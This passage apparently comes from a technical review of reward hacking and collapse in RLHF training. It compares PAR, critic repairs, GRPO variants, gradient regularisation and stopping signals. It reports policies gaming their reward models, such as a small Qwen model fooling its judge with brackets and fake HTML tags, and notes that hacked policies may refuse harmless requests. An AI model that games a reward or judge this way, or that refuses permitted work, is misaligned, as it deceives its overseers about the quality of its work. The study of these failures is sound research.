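The team repeated the PPO comparison on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between dialogue replies. This part has about 43,000 training examples. In the January version, PAR kept a high win rate on this data for a full epoch with Gemma2-2B. The 2025 version also included Llama3-8B, a larger model from Meta, and the later version extended the HH-RLHF runs to four base models.

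In the ordinary PPO run on Gemma2-9B mentioned at the start, reward hacking lasted about a thousand steps before the collapse. If noise had been the original cause, PPO should have had difficulty raising the proxy reward before or during the loss of quality, but it did not. The collapse may have followed because the policy's text had become unlike the text the critic and the reward model had been trained on.

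This order of events suggests that steadier updates could have prevented the collapse but would not have prevented the hacking. But it comes from a single run, and other runs may not follow the same order. The examples that Fu and colleagues print from the final checkpoint of Gemma2-2B's January run include the incoherent text about nebulae and silicon, which by itself could come from either kind of failure.

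The later version also includes a human check of 200 examples. This helps because every win rate in the paper comes from DeepSeek-V3, and a policy could learn habits that score well with both the reward model and the judge. A percentage from 200 examples has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the sample is large enough to reveal a judge that prefers nonsense but too small to confirm a 4-point lead over min-max scaling.

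### Seeds and replications

Because win rates on the test prompts have a standard error of about 2.9 points, the measured win rate of the best-scoring checkpoint on a training curve tends to be too high. If all ten checkpoints of a run had a true win rate of 70% and their errors were independent, the highest measured win rate would be about 74%. Testing the chosen checkpoints again on AlpacaEval, as the January version does, removes most of this bias.

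None of this matters for the difference between 70.81% and 0.10%. The larger uncertainty there is how much the time of failure varies between runs, and Fu and colleagues report no repeated seeds for PPO. One run per method can show that ordinary PPO can fail within an epoch at these settings, but not how often it does or whether min-max scaling would fail in the second epoch every time.

The runs with different transforms also share one reward model and its flaws, so the common threshold at a score of 6 may be partly an accident of that model. Ackermann and colleagues instead repeated the whole pipeline with different seeds, including the supervised model and the reward model. They note that results can vary heavily with the reward model's accuracy and the starting policy's quality. Fu and colleagues' later version adds more base models, which partly substitutes for this kind of repetition,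 but those experiments come from the same team and code.

No other team appears to have published a rerun of the PPO comparison. The nearest thing to an independent replication is by Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *GEOALIGN*, who used PAR as one of several baselines for a method of their own. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, the relative of PPO that has no critic. On HH-RLHF, another language model scored the results from 0 to 1:

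| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.4305 | 0.4473 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.8354 | 0.8672 |
| GRPO with PAR | 0.8491 | 0.8761 |
| GEOALIGN | 0.8885 | 0.8894 |

PAR improved slightly on plain GRPO for both models. However, the reward model's scores averaged only about 0.05 before training and 0.084 after it. PAR's sigmoid departs from a straight line by less than 0.1% between −0.1 and 0.1, and GRPO's normalisation cancels any linear change to the reward. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first, PAR and plain GRPO were nearly the same algorithm, and the improvement of about 0.01 was mostly chance.

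The mathematics experiments show how much results can differ by chance. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With only two possible rewards, any increasing transform is equivalent to a linear one, so PAR should again make no difference under GRPO. Average accuracy with PAR was 39.33%, against 39.81% for plain GRPO, on the smaller model, and 54.97% against 54.78% on the larger one. Two runs of what should be the same method differed by up to about half a point, while GEOALIGN's gains over plain GRPO were only 0.6 and 1.2 points.

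Zhou and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some of the rewards on HH-RLHF, giving responses that had scored below their group's average the highest reward in the group and those above it the lowest. With 10% of the rewards corrupted, the reward model's average score fell from 0.0839 to 0.0808 under plain GRPO and from 0.0841 to 0.0814 with PAR. The difference between the methods is tiny, and the score is the proxy reward, which is a weak measure of quality. The corrupted rewards also stayed within the range of the genuine ones, so a bounded transform had no extreme scores to compress.

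Another of their experiments concerns variance but does not use PAR. GEOALIGN identifies responses that seem to push the policy in an unusual direction compared with the rest of the batch and replaces them with more typical ones. The team also tried the reverse, training more often on the unusual responses, which should make the updates noisier. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 39.81% to 39.71%, and the reward model's average score on HH-RLHF fell from 0.0839 to 0.0834. The drop in accuracy is smaller than the gap between plain GRPO and PAR on the same task, where the two methods should have been identical.

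## Experiments that change the critic or the advantage estimate

Every reward transform changes both the policy's incentive and the critic's targets. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the reward unchanged and either fixing the critic or using a method without one. If an unstable critic shortens the early-stopping window, either change should lengthen it.

### Repairing the critic

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) changed how PPO trains the critic, but not the reward. The experiments used 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on three benchmarks: FrontierCS (open-ended programming problems with a graded score), AIME24 (competition mathematics) and Search-R1 (questions that take several rounds of searching). A program or a known answer determines the reward on these tasks, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The experiments can therefore show reward collapse but hardly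 reward hacking.

They trace part of the instability to prompts whose returns are unusually noisy. For a return $R$ from state $s$, the squared length of the gradient in the critic's last layer is, on average, proportional to

$$\big(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R\mid s).$$

The first term is the critic's squared error in predicting the expected return, and the second is the variance of the returns, which training the critic does not reduce. Suppose the critic is off by 0.5 on two prompts whose returns have standard deviations of 1 and 10. The sum is 1.25 for the first prompt and 100.25 for the second, although the critic's error is the same on both.

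To fix this, they divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns, estimated from 16 or 32 responses to that prompt. In the example, the two sums become 1.25 and 1.0025. The mean return is still the best prediction for each prompt, and the policy's reward doesn't change. When Zhou and colleagues measured critic gradients at three checkpoints, with 512 responses at each, prompts with more variable returns did produce larger gradients, especially later in training. The weighting removed most of this pattern.

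The weighting balances the critic loss across prompts but not across responses to the same prompt. If the earlier batch of 32 responses had all come from one prompt, the return of 14 would still supply about 80% of that prompt's critic loss. The team therefore also splits each batch of 512 responses into four critic updates. An outlier that triggers gradient clipping then shrinks the gradient contributions of 127 other responses instead of 511, but each update is noisier because it averages over fewer responses. Without the weighting, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in the score into a lasting collapse.

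Another fault comes from responses that run into the length limit. Developers often leave these out of training because their rewards are unreliable. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy finishes a response, and let $m$ and $m'$ be the mean rewards of finished and unfinished responses. If the policy trains only on finished responses, its expected update, ignoring PPO's clip, is

$$p\,\nabla m + (m-V)\,\nabla p.$$

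A critic that also trains only on finished responses learns $V = m$, so the second term vanishes and nothing pushes the policy to finish. If unfinished responses earn 0, a policy that finishes half its responses, with a mean reward of 0.6 on those, averages 0.3 overall. One that finishes 5%, with a mean of 0.9 on those, averages 0.045, yet this training favors it. In the FrontierCS run with this setup, the reward of finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%.

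A bias in the critic's training data caused this, and larger batches would not have removed it. The result would look like reward hacking on a graph that showed only finished responses. Training the critic on every response gives $m - V = (1-p)(m-m')$, which is positive when finished responses get higher rewards than unfinished ones, so the updates again push the policy toward finishing.

EasyPPO, which combines all three changes, trained stably for 200 to 300 updates on every task, while each of the other methods collapsed on at least one. The best checkpoints differed less, with EasyPPO's best validation scores beating ordinary PPO's by 1.92 points out of 100 on FrontierCS, 1.46 on AIME24 and 3.74 on Search-R1. The relative gains that Zhou and colleagues report imply that PPO's best scores were about 12.9, 64.0 and 39.5. As with PAR, the main benefit was that the policy did not deteriorate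 later in training.

The FrontierCS comparison was also repeated three times with the strongest baseline, which used the same filtering but none of EasyPPO's other critic changes. Two of the three baseline runs collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did. This is good evidence that how the critic is trained can determine whether a run collapses.

It is less clear whether variance alone was responsible. The team set $\lambda = 1$ and made one policy update per batch, so in ordinary PPO the critic acted only as a baseline and the ratio clip never took effect. The critic's errors should therefore have added noise but hardly any bias. In the filtered runs, however, those errors also changed $m - V$, which changed the pressure to finish responses.

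The results support the premise of DVPO (December 2025) that noise can ruin training by corrupting value estimates. They don't show whether the same repair would delay reward hacking under a learned reward model. The repair might even speed up hacking on some prompts. When a policy has just started using an exploit, only some of its responses to a prompt use it, so returns on that prompt vary a lot. The weighting then slows the critic's learning on that prompt, and a lagging critic reinforces the exploit.

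### When a critic helps

Pan and colleagues use explained variance, the share of the variance in returns that the critic accounts for, to decide when PPO should rely on its critic. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's error, $P_B$ the variance of the true expected return across states, and $N$ the sampling noise in the returns. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage has variance $N + P_A$ if PPO subtracts the critic's prediction and $N + P_B$ if it subtracts a constant. The explained variance is therefore

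$$1-\frac{N+P_A}{N+P_B} = \frac{P_B-P_A}{N+P_B}.$$

It is positive exactly when the critic has less error than a constant baseline, and it equals the proportion of the advantage's variance that the critic removes. With $N = 3$, $P_B = 1$ and $P_A = 0.5$, the critic has half as much error as the constant but reduces the variance of the advantage by only 12.5%.

EVPO computes the critic's explained variance for each group of responses to one prompt. If it is positive, EVPO subtracts the critic's predictions; otherwise, it subtracts the group's mean return. This test doesn't detect a constant error in the predictions, because adding 2 to every prediction, for example, leaves the explained variance unchanged even though it makes the policy gradient noisier.

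Before testing EVPO, the team added random noise to the predictions of a trained critic for FrozenLake, a small grid game. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew and collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10, about 20 times the size of a typical prediction (about 0.5). In FrozenLake and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, learning was faster and steadier when they either ignored the critic at the start of training or first trained it alone for 200 steps.

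These experiments show that errors in the critic can harm the policy even when the reward is correct. The table gives the best validation success rates in the main comparison, which used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters for mathematics and 3 billion for the other tasks. WebShop is a simulated shopping site.

| Task | Before RL | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9% | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
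| FrozenLake | 13.3% | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 2.5% | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 33.2% | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

Each rate comes from 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so EVPO's lead of about 4 points in mathematics could be chance. Its lead in Sokoban is much too large to be chance. GRPO, which has no critic, learned little in Sokoban, so removing the critic did more harm than good there.

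Using the critic too rarely could also make training collapse. When Pan and colleagues required an explained variance above 0.1 or 0.2 before using the critic, training went well at first but failed later. A threshold below zero slowed early training. Zero worked best of the five thresholds they tried, as their theory predicts.

All these runs measured success on the task itself, so their results concern stability and final scores. Pan and colleagues caution that explained variance may behave differently with learned reward models. High explained variance can also be misleading, because the returns of a collapsed policy can be very predictable. In the EasyPPO experiments, one baseline used a critic that predicted a distribution of returns, and the critic's explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

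### How much variance reduction a language model needs

Training a pretrained language model with PPO may require little variance reduction. The model already writes fluent, relevant text, unlike a robot that starts with random movements, and a low learning rate averages the noise over many updates. If so, a simple advantage estimate should be enough.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues went in this direction in 2024 with *Back to Basics*, which replaces PPO with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. According to Fu and colleagues, the emphasis of that work is on simplicity and stability. The policy writes $M$ responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the others:

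$$r_i-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j = \frac{M}{M-1}\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

If rewards on the prompt have variance $v$, this advantage has variance $v + v/(M-1)$. A critic that predicted the prompt's mean reward exactly would reduce that to $v$. With five responses, a critic is therefore the better whole-response baseline only if its error variance is below $v/4$. For $v = 4$, that means a typical error of less than 1 point, and the limit tightens as $M$ grows. A critic can still help by distinguishing good partial responses from bad ones, which a single baseline per prompt can't do.

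Ackermann and colleagues used almost the same estimator. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. With a KL penalty, it raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries from 17.8% to 62.2%, as judged by a gold reward model. Training without a critic clearly works when the policy writes one short response, but the Sokoban results show that a pretrained policy isn't always enough to make it work. Sokoban has many turns and only one final outcome, whereas the RLHF runs discussed here are much closer to summarisation.

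The less an ordinary RLHF run needs variance reduction, the more of PAR's benefit must come from its effect on incentives. The runs in which Fu and colleagues replaced PPO with other algorithms are relevant here.

### PAR with A2C and GRPO

In the later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues trained four base models on HH-RLHF with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older relative of PPO. Their A2C keeps the critic and the generalised advantage estimates but omits ratio clipping, value clipping and advantage normalisation. Without PAR, it collapsed on Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B but not on Llama3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B.

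The collapses fit the idea that large rewards are dangerous when training uses a critic. However, all four ordinary runs used an unbounded reward and a critic, so the combination does not always lead to failure within the length of a run. The models also differ in their reward models' scores and in training settings.

In A2C, the policy gradient scales with the reward, and nothing rescales it before the optimiser. PAR would therefore limit the influence of extreme scores on the policy even with a perfect critic. It also makes the KL penalty heavier relative to the reward, as it does in PPO. Normalising A2C's advantages while keeping the raw reward would show how much of PAR's benefit comes from reward scale.

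The January version of the paper reports no reward hacking with GRPO on Gemma2-2B and UltraFeedback, and Fu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO has no critic. The win rate declined slightly late in the run, but the proxy reward declined with it. PAR did slightly better than plain GRPO in the later stages.

The later version reports reward hacking under GRPO on Llama3.1-8B. The win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while the run with PAR ended near 0.62. Reward hacking therefore does not require a critic. If these win rates come from 256 test prompts, as in the team's other runs, the final 10-point gap is a little over twice its standard error.

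The learning rates complicate the comparison with A2C. On Llama3.1-8B, the policy's learning rate was 20 times higher under GRPO than under A2C. GRPO may have reached the hacking phase because it moved the policy much further, and A2C may have avoided failure because it barely reached that phase. Comparing the runs at the same KL distance would be more informative than comparing them at the same step.

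### What group normalisation does to PAR

The smaller effect of PAR under GRPO might seem to support the critic explanation, since a method without a critic has no critic to steady. But GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation offers another explanation. Take two responses with unequal rewards $a > b$. Their mean is $(a+b)/2$, and their standard deviation is $(a-b)/2$, so their normalised advantages are

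$$\frac{a-\frac{a+b}{2}}{\frac{a-b}{2}} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{b-\frac{a+b}{2}}{\frac{a-b}{2}} = -1.$$

This is true however small the difference is, so group normalisation undoes PAR's compression of the gap between two very high scores.

PPO normalises across prompts, so it preserves most of the compression. The table compares two prompts with two responses each. The policy's scores are already far above the reference on one prompt and close to it on the other. Each response counts as a single choice, the KL penalty is left out, and the critic is exact.

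| | High-scoring prompt | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Centred rewards | 4 and 6 | −1 and 1 |
| PAR rewards | 0.982 and 0.998 | 0.269 and 0.731 |
| A2C advantages | ∓0.008 | ∓0.231 |
| PPO advantages, normalised over both prompts | ∓0.05 | ∓1.41 |
| GRPO advantages | ∓1 | ∓1 |

Under A2C and PPO, the ordinary prompt has about 30 times as much influence as the high-scoring one. Under GRPO, the two prompts have equal influence, so the policy keeps learning from the high-scoring prompt as if its responses still differed a lot.

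With more than two responses, PAR does change the relative advantages. For five responses with centred rewards of 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, plain GRPO gives advantages of −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. PAR changes these to −1.71, −0.46, 0.31, 0.78 and 1.07. The advantage of the highest-reward response falls by about a quarter, but the standard deviation of the advantages is still 1.

GRPO also weakens PAR's influence on the KL penalty. In the pseudo-code of Fu and colleagues, GRPO adds the penalty to the loss after normalising the rewards, so the rewards' original scale no longer matters. PAR therefore loses two of its likely benefits for reasons unrelated to the critic.

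In the Llama runs, PAR still finished 10 points ahead, even though there was no critic to stabilize and most of PAR's saturation had been undone. The lead could come from weaker advantages for the most extreme responses in each group, or from chance, since there was only one pair of runs.

Dr. GRPO would allow a cleaner experiment because it has no critic and preserves PAR's compression of the reward. If PAR lengthened the early-stopping window as much under Dr. GRPO as under PPO, a steadier critic could not be the main reason PAR works. If PAR had no effect on the window under Dr. GRPO, the critic explanation would be much stronger.

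Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes further and removes the reward score from the policy's loss. It trains the policy on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big).$$

The later version of Fu and colleagues' paper applies DPO to a fixed set of human preferences, with no critic and no reward to bound. The January version uses an online form, in which the policy generates both responses and the one the reward model scores higher is the winner. PAR would make no difference there, because an increasing transform doesn't change which response scores higher. DPO's loss also has a kind of saturation, as its gradient shrinks once the policy strongly favours the chosen response.

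Ackermann and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO on summarisation, again using win rates from the gold model. "Resets" is a version of GRPO with a changing reference model.

| Model | DPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

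DPO avoids critic error and noisy advantages, yet it never beat GRPO. This is weak evidence about variance, because DPO also learns from fixed pairs, while GRPO gets scores for new responses. The win rates also do not show how long either method would have stayed near its peak.

### Sharp maxima and gradient size

The resets come from a different explanation of reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked responses are often at sharp maxima of the proxy reward, where a small change to the response changes its score a lot. If true quality varies smoothly, these large changes in score must be reward model errors.

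They put a number on this. Consider pairs of responses that lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but have proxy rewards that differ by more than $K$. Suppose true quality can change by at most $L\delta$ over that distance, with $L\delta < K$. If the policy produces such pairs with probability $P$, the reward model's preference loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

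For each such pair, the reward model predicts a preference stronger than $\sigma(K)$, while the true preference is at most $\sigma(L\delta)$. The extra loss is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which Pinsker's inequality bounds from below. With $K = 3$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$, the extra loss is at least 0.022. Random guessing has a loss of 0.693, so the guaranteed extra loss is modest unless sharp pairs are common.

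The rest of the argument links sharp maxima in the space of responses to sharp maxima in the policy's weights, and it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Text is discrete, and there is no obvious measure of distance between two responses, so the theory is better as motivation than as a proof about language models.

The proposed remedy, gradient regularisation, penalises the squared length of the policy gradient. It estimates the penalty's effect from two gradients, one computed at the current weights and one after a small step along the gradient.

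A one-weight example shows how this could stop an exploit. Suppose the policy uses an overrated phrase with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, and the phrase adds a bonus $b$ to the reward. The exact gradient of the expected bonus is $b\,p(1-p)$. It grows from about $0.01b$ when $p = 0.01$ to $0.25b$ when $p = 0.5$, and shrinks again once the policy uses the phrase almost every time. Subtracting $\gamma/2$ times its square from the objective, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, changes the gradient to

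$$b\,p(1-p)\big[1-\gamma b\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\big].$$

The product $p(1-p)(1-2p)$ is at most about 0.096. If $\gamma b$ is 5, the bracket stays positive and the phrase still comes to dominate the policy's outputs. If $\gamma b$ is 20, the bracket reaches zero at about $p = 0.06$, and the policy stops there. The penalty therefore blocks the large bonus but not the small one. It would also block a genuine improvement of the same size as the large bonus, unless real improvements tend to be more gradual, as the theory assumes.

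This example has no noise in the gradient, so a rising gradient norm during hacking need not mean rising variance. At $p = 0.5$, where the gradient is largest, a baseline equal to the mean reward would even make the sampled gradient noiseless. In a real run, the measured norm mixes the two. For a batch of $n$ independent responses with average gradient $\hat g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(g)}{n}.$$

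A penalty on the measured norm thus favours both policies with less gradient noise and policies in flatter regions. Ackermann and colleagues do not separate these effects, so their results can't rule out a role for variance.

The first test used reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient norm jumped after each reset and then fell. The sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's preference loss on the policy's own responses fell with it. The policy seemed to settle in regions where the reward model was more accurate.

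A looser KL penalty alone can't explain the improvement from resets. Each reset does loosen the penalty. By the formula for the optimal policy, each period between resets multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{u/\beta}$, so $i$ periods have the same optimum as one run with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. But no fixed coefficient matched the resets on a plot of gold score against KL distance, so the path of training mattered. Slower training alone can't explain the result either, because the resets reached higher gold scores.

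Ackermann and colleagues then tested gradient regularisation without a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. They stopped each run early based on the win rate on training prompts.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
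| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Because of the early stopping, these figures approximate the best checkpoint of each run. Gradient regularisation improved the best checkpoint at every model size, whereas PAR did not improve it in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The gains over the KL penalty are under 2 points for the two smaller models and 6.4 points for the largest. Gradient regularisation had the greatest advantage when the reward model was weak. Reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation with the most accurate of three reward models for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

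Another of their experiments used a bounded reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, again without a critic. The judge, a small language model, saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. For comparison, they trained the same models with a rule that checked the answer.

| Test accuracy | 0.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule | 1.5B, judge |
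|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge by adding brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the gradient norm increased when the two began to diverge. The larger policy trained with the judge ended far below its starting accuracy, but reached 72.9% when trained with the same algorithm and the rule-based reward. The smaller model's results are averages over three seeds, and the larger model's come from single runs.

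The policies hacked the reward even though a score between 1 and 5 can't have a variance above 4 and there was no critic for noisy returns to destabilize. A bound on the reward can therefore fail to prevent severe hacking even when critic error is impossible. The experiment doesn't test PAR's saturation, because the judge's scores don't flatten relative to a reference response as PAR's do.

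## Signals and rules for stopping a training run

In the school mathematics experiment, the answer key showed when the policy began to exploit its judge. Developers training a general chatbot have no answer key or gold reward model, so they need other signs that true quality has started to fall. They can detect the fall late and still return to a better version of the model if they saved a checkpoint inside the early-stopping window.

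### Six signals

| Signal | What it measures | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out win rate | How often a judge prefers the policy's responses to the starting model's | New responses and judge calls at every test | Sampling noise, and habits that the judge overrates too |
| KL distance | How far the policy has moved | Almost none, since PPO already computes the log ratios | The same distance can mean improvement or damage |
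| Response length | Verbosity | None | Some hacked responses are short |
| Critic loss | Squared error of the critic's predictions | None | It depends on the reward's scale, and a collapsed policy can be easy to predict |
| Gradient norm | Steepness of the training objective, mixed with sampling noise | None | It changes with the batch size and the reward's scale |
| Plateau in training reward | Whether the policy still earns more of the reward that PPO uses | None | A bounded reward flattens even if the proxy reward keeps rising |

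The win rate is the only one of the six signals that comes close to measuring quality, but it is also the only expensive one. With 256 prompts and a judge that sees each pair in both orders, one test takes 512 judgements. The judge must also agree with people. Two members of Fu and colleagues' team each annotated the same 200 comparisons from a PAR run. The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the comparisons and with the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, on about 75%. The overall win rates were closer, at 70.0% and 71.5% for the annotators and 68.5% for the judge. Individual verdicts can be wrong fairly often without distorting the average, as long as the errors roughly cancel out. However, the win rate in that PAR run kept improving, so the sample probably contained few of the hacked responses that a judge most needs to recognise.

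An average can also hide a decline on one kind of prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a new reward model called InfoRM removed the late fall in win rate on ordinary requests for help. The win rate still fell late in training on prompts that test harmlessness, so a team that tested only helpfulness would have seen no reason to stop.

Response length would have worked quite well as a stopping signal in Fu and colleagues' main comparison. At the end of the epoch, six of the nine methods produced responses more than 1.5 times as long as the supervised model's, and all six had lost over 20 points of win rate since their best checkpoint. The other three had lost less than 10. But the 1.5 cut-off was chosen in hindsight, and WARM had lost 9 points even though its responses were the shortest of the nine. Length would also miss a policy that learns to refuse harmless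 requests, a common form of reward hacking, because refusals are short.

No study appears to have tested KL distance, critic loss or gradient norm as a rule for stopping PPO. If a team has measured the win rate throughout one run, the KL distance at which the win rate peaked could serve as a provisional limit for later runs with the same reward model. Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same distance, which offers some support for this. A limit on critic loss would be harder to reuse, since a bounded reward shrinks the loss without necessarily improving the critic. The gradient norm rose in Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment when the judge's scores and true accuracy diverged, but so far this has been observed in only a few runs.

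### The plateau in training reward

In their PPO runs with PAR, Fu and colleagues found that the reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so they propose the plateau as a practical signal to stop. The reward curve is already in the training log, and relying on it would reduce the need for external tests.

The trouble is that a saturating reward levels off whatever happens to quality. Suppose the policy is steadily getting better at exploiting the reward model, and its centred reward rises by exactly 1 between checkpoints:

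| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| PAR reward | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The PAR reward looks flat from about the fifth checkpoint, although the proxy reward keeps rising without slowing. The plateau comes when the policy's scores are about 4 above the reference. It would come at the same point whether quality had peaked at the second checkpoint or had not yet peaked at the seventh. Fu and colleagues found that preference scores became unreliable above about 0.8, which this policy passes before the third checkpoint. If quality started to fall at that score, the plateau would come too late to signal when to stop.

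Plotting the untransformed proxy reward next to the transformed one partly clarifies why the transformed reward has plateaued. If the untransformed reward is still climbing, the transform has produced the plateau. If both curves are flat, the policy has largely stopped gaining score, but that doesn't prove the policy is good. In the ordinary PPO run on Gemma2-9B, the proxy reward must have levelled off just before the collapse, when reward hacking had already been under way for about a thousand steps.

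Quality can also fall without a plateau in the proxy reward. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO and PAR, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate declined. Gemma2-9B showed a milder divergence between about steps 3,400 and 4,200. A developer waiting for a plateau would have kept training through both declines. Since GRPO's normalisation undoes much of PAR's saturation, the plateau may be a better stopping signal under PPO.

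Fu and colleagues do not specify how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau, or compare checkpoints chosen at the plateau with those chosen by win rate. A proper test would define the plateau in advance, stop several runs when they reach it, and measure how much worse each stopped model is than the best checkpoint from its run.

### A rule with a proof

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that a stopping rule similar to stopping at the plateau can prevent any decline in true reward. The rule compares the gain in proxy reward with how far the policy has moved, and does not use training time.

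They describe a policy $\pi$ by its occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$, a vector listing how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the vector $R$ lists the reward for each state and action, the expected return is

$$J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi\cdot R.$$

In the space of occupancy measures, a reward function is a direction, and the proxy and true rewards differ by an angle $\theta$. The possible occupancy measures fill a solid with flat faces. Inside the solid, training can move straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if $\theta$ is below 90°. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face. If the new direction points away from the true reward's direction, the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

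Let $R_1$ be the proxy reward, restricted to the directions in which occupancy measures can vary. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\|} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|.$$

If the next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction, the left side equals $\|R_1\|\cos\varphi$. The condition is therefore $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, or $\varphi > 90° - \theta$. Beyond that angle, some possible true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy points more than 90° away from the step, so the step could lower the true reward. With $\theta = 30°$, training stops when a step raises the proxy reward by less than half as much as a step of the same length along the proxy's direction would. With $\theta = 10°$, it stops when the gain falls below 17% of that maximum.

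The guarantee requires a correct upper limit on $\theta$. If the real angle exceeds that limit, the stopped policy may be as bad as one from unrestricted training. Karwowski and colleagues also assume that the proxy gain per unit of movement keeps shrinking during training. If it does, the rule picks the checkpoint with the best worst-case true reward. If it doesn't, the rule may stop at a poorer checkpoint but still prevents a decline.

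They tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when the proxy was close to the true reward. Most runs would never have declined, so the rule often stopped training that was still raising the true reward.

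Nobody can currently apply the guarantee to a language model. The model's states are all the partial texts it could write, which are too many to list, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that estimating occupancy measures from samples may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The angle is at least as hard to find, because it depends on the reward model's scores for every possible text, including nonsense that the policy never writes. Knowing that the reward model is 70% accurate on ordinary pairs isn't enough to work it out.

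Measuring the gain in proxy reward against how far the policy has moved is still useful. When the learning rate drops, the proxy reward flattens against training steps even if nothing else has changed. It may not flatten against KL distance, because the policy is also moving more slowly. But the theorem uses a different distance, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a plateau on the KL plot.

### Outliers among the policy's responses

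Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measures how many of the policy's responses look unlike the starting model's, without using the reward.

The calculation begins with InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from that vector. An ordinary reward model computes the score directly from the language model's internal state. InfoRM's training objective favours vectors that predict people's preferences and penalises other information about the text. The space of these vectors is called the latent space.

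The next step is to measure distance in that space. The supervised model and the policy both write responses, and InfoRM turns each one into a vector. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the supervised model's vectors. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a policy response with vector $s$ is

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu).$$

The covariance scales each difference relative to the usual spread. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 in the first feature adds 25 to $d^2$, while the same difference in the second adds 0.25.

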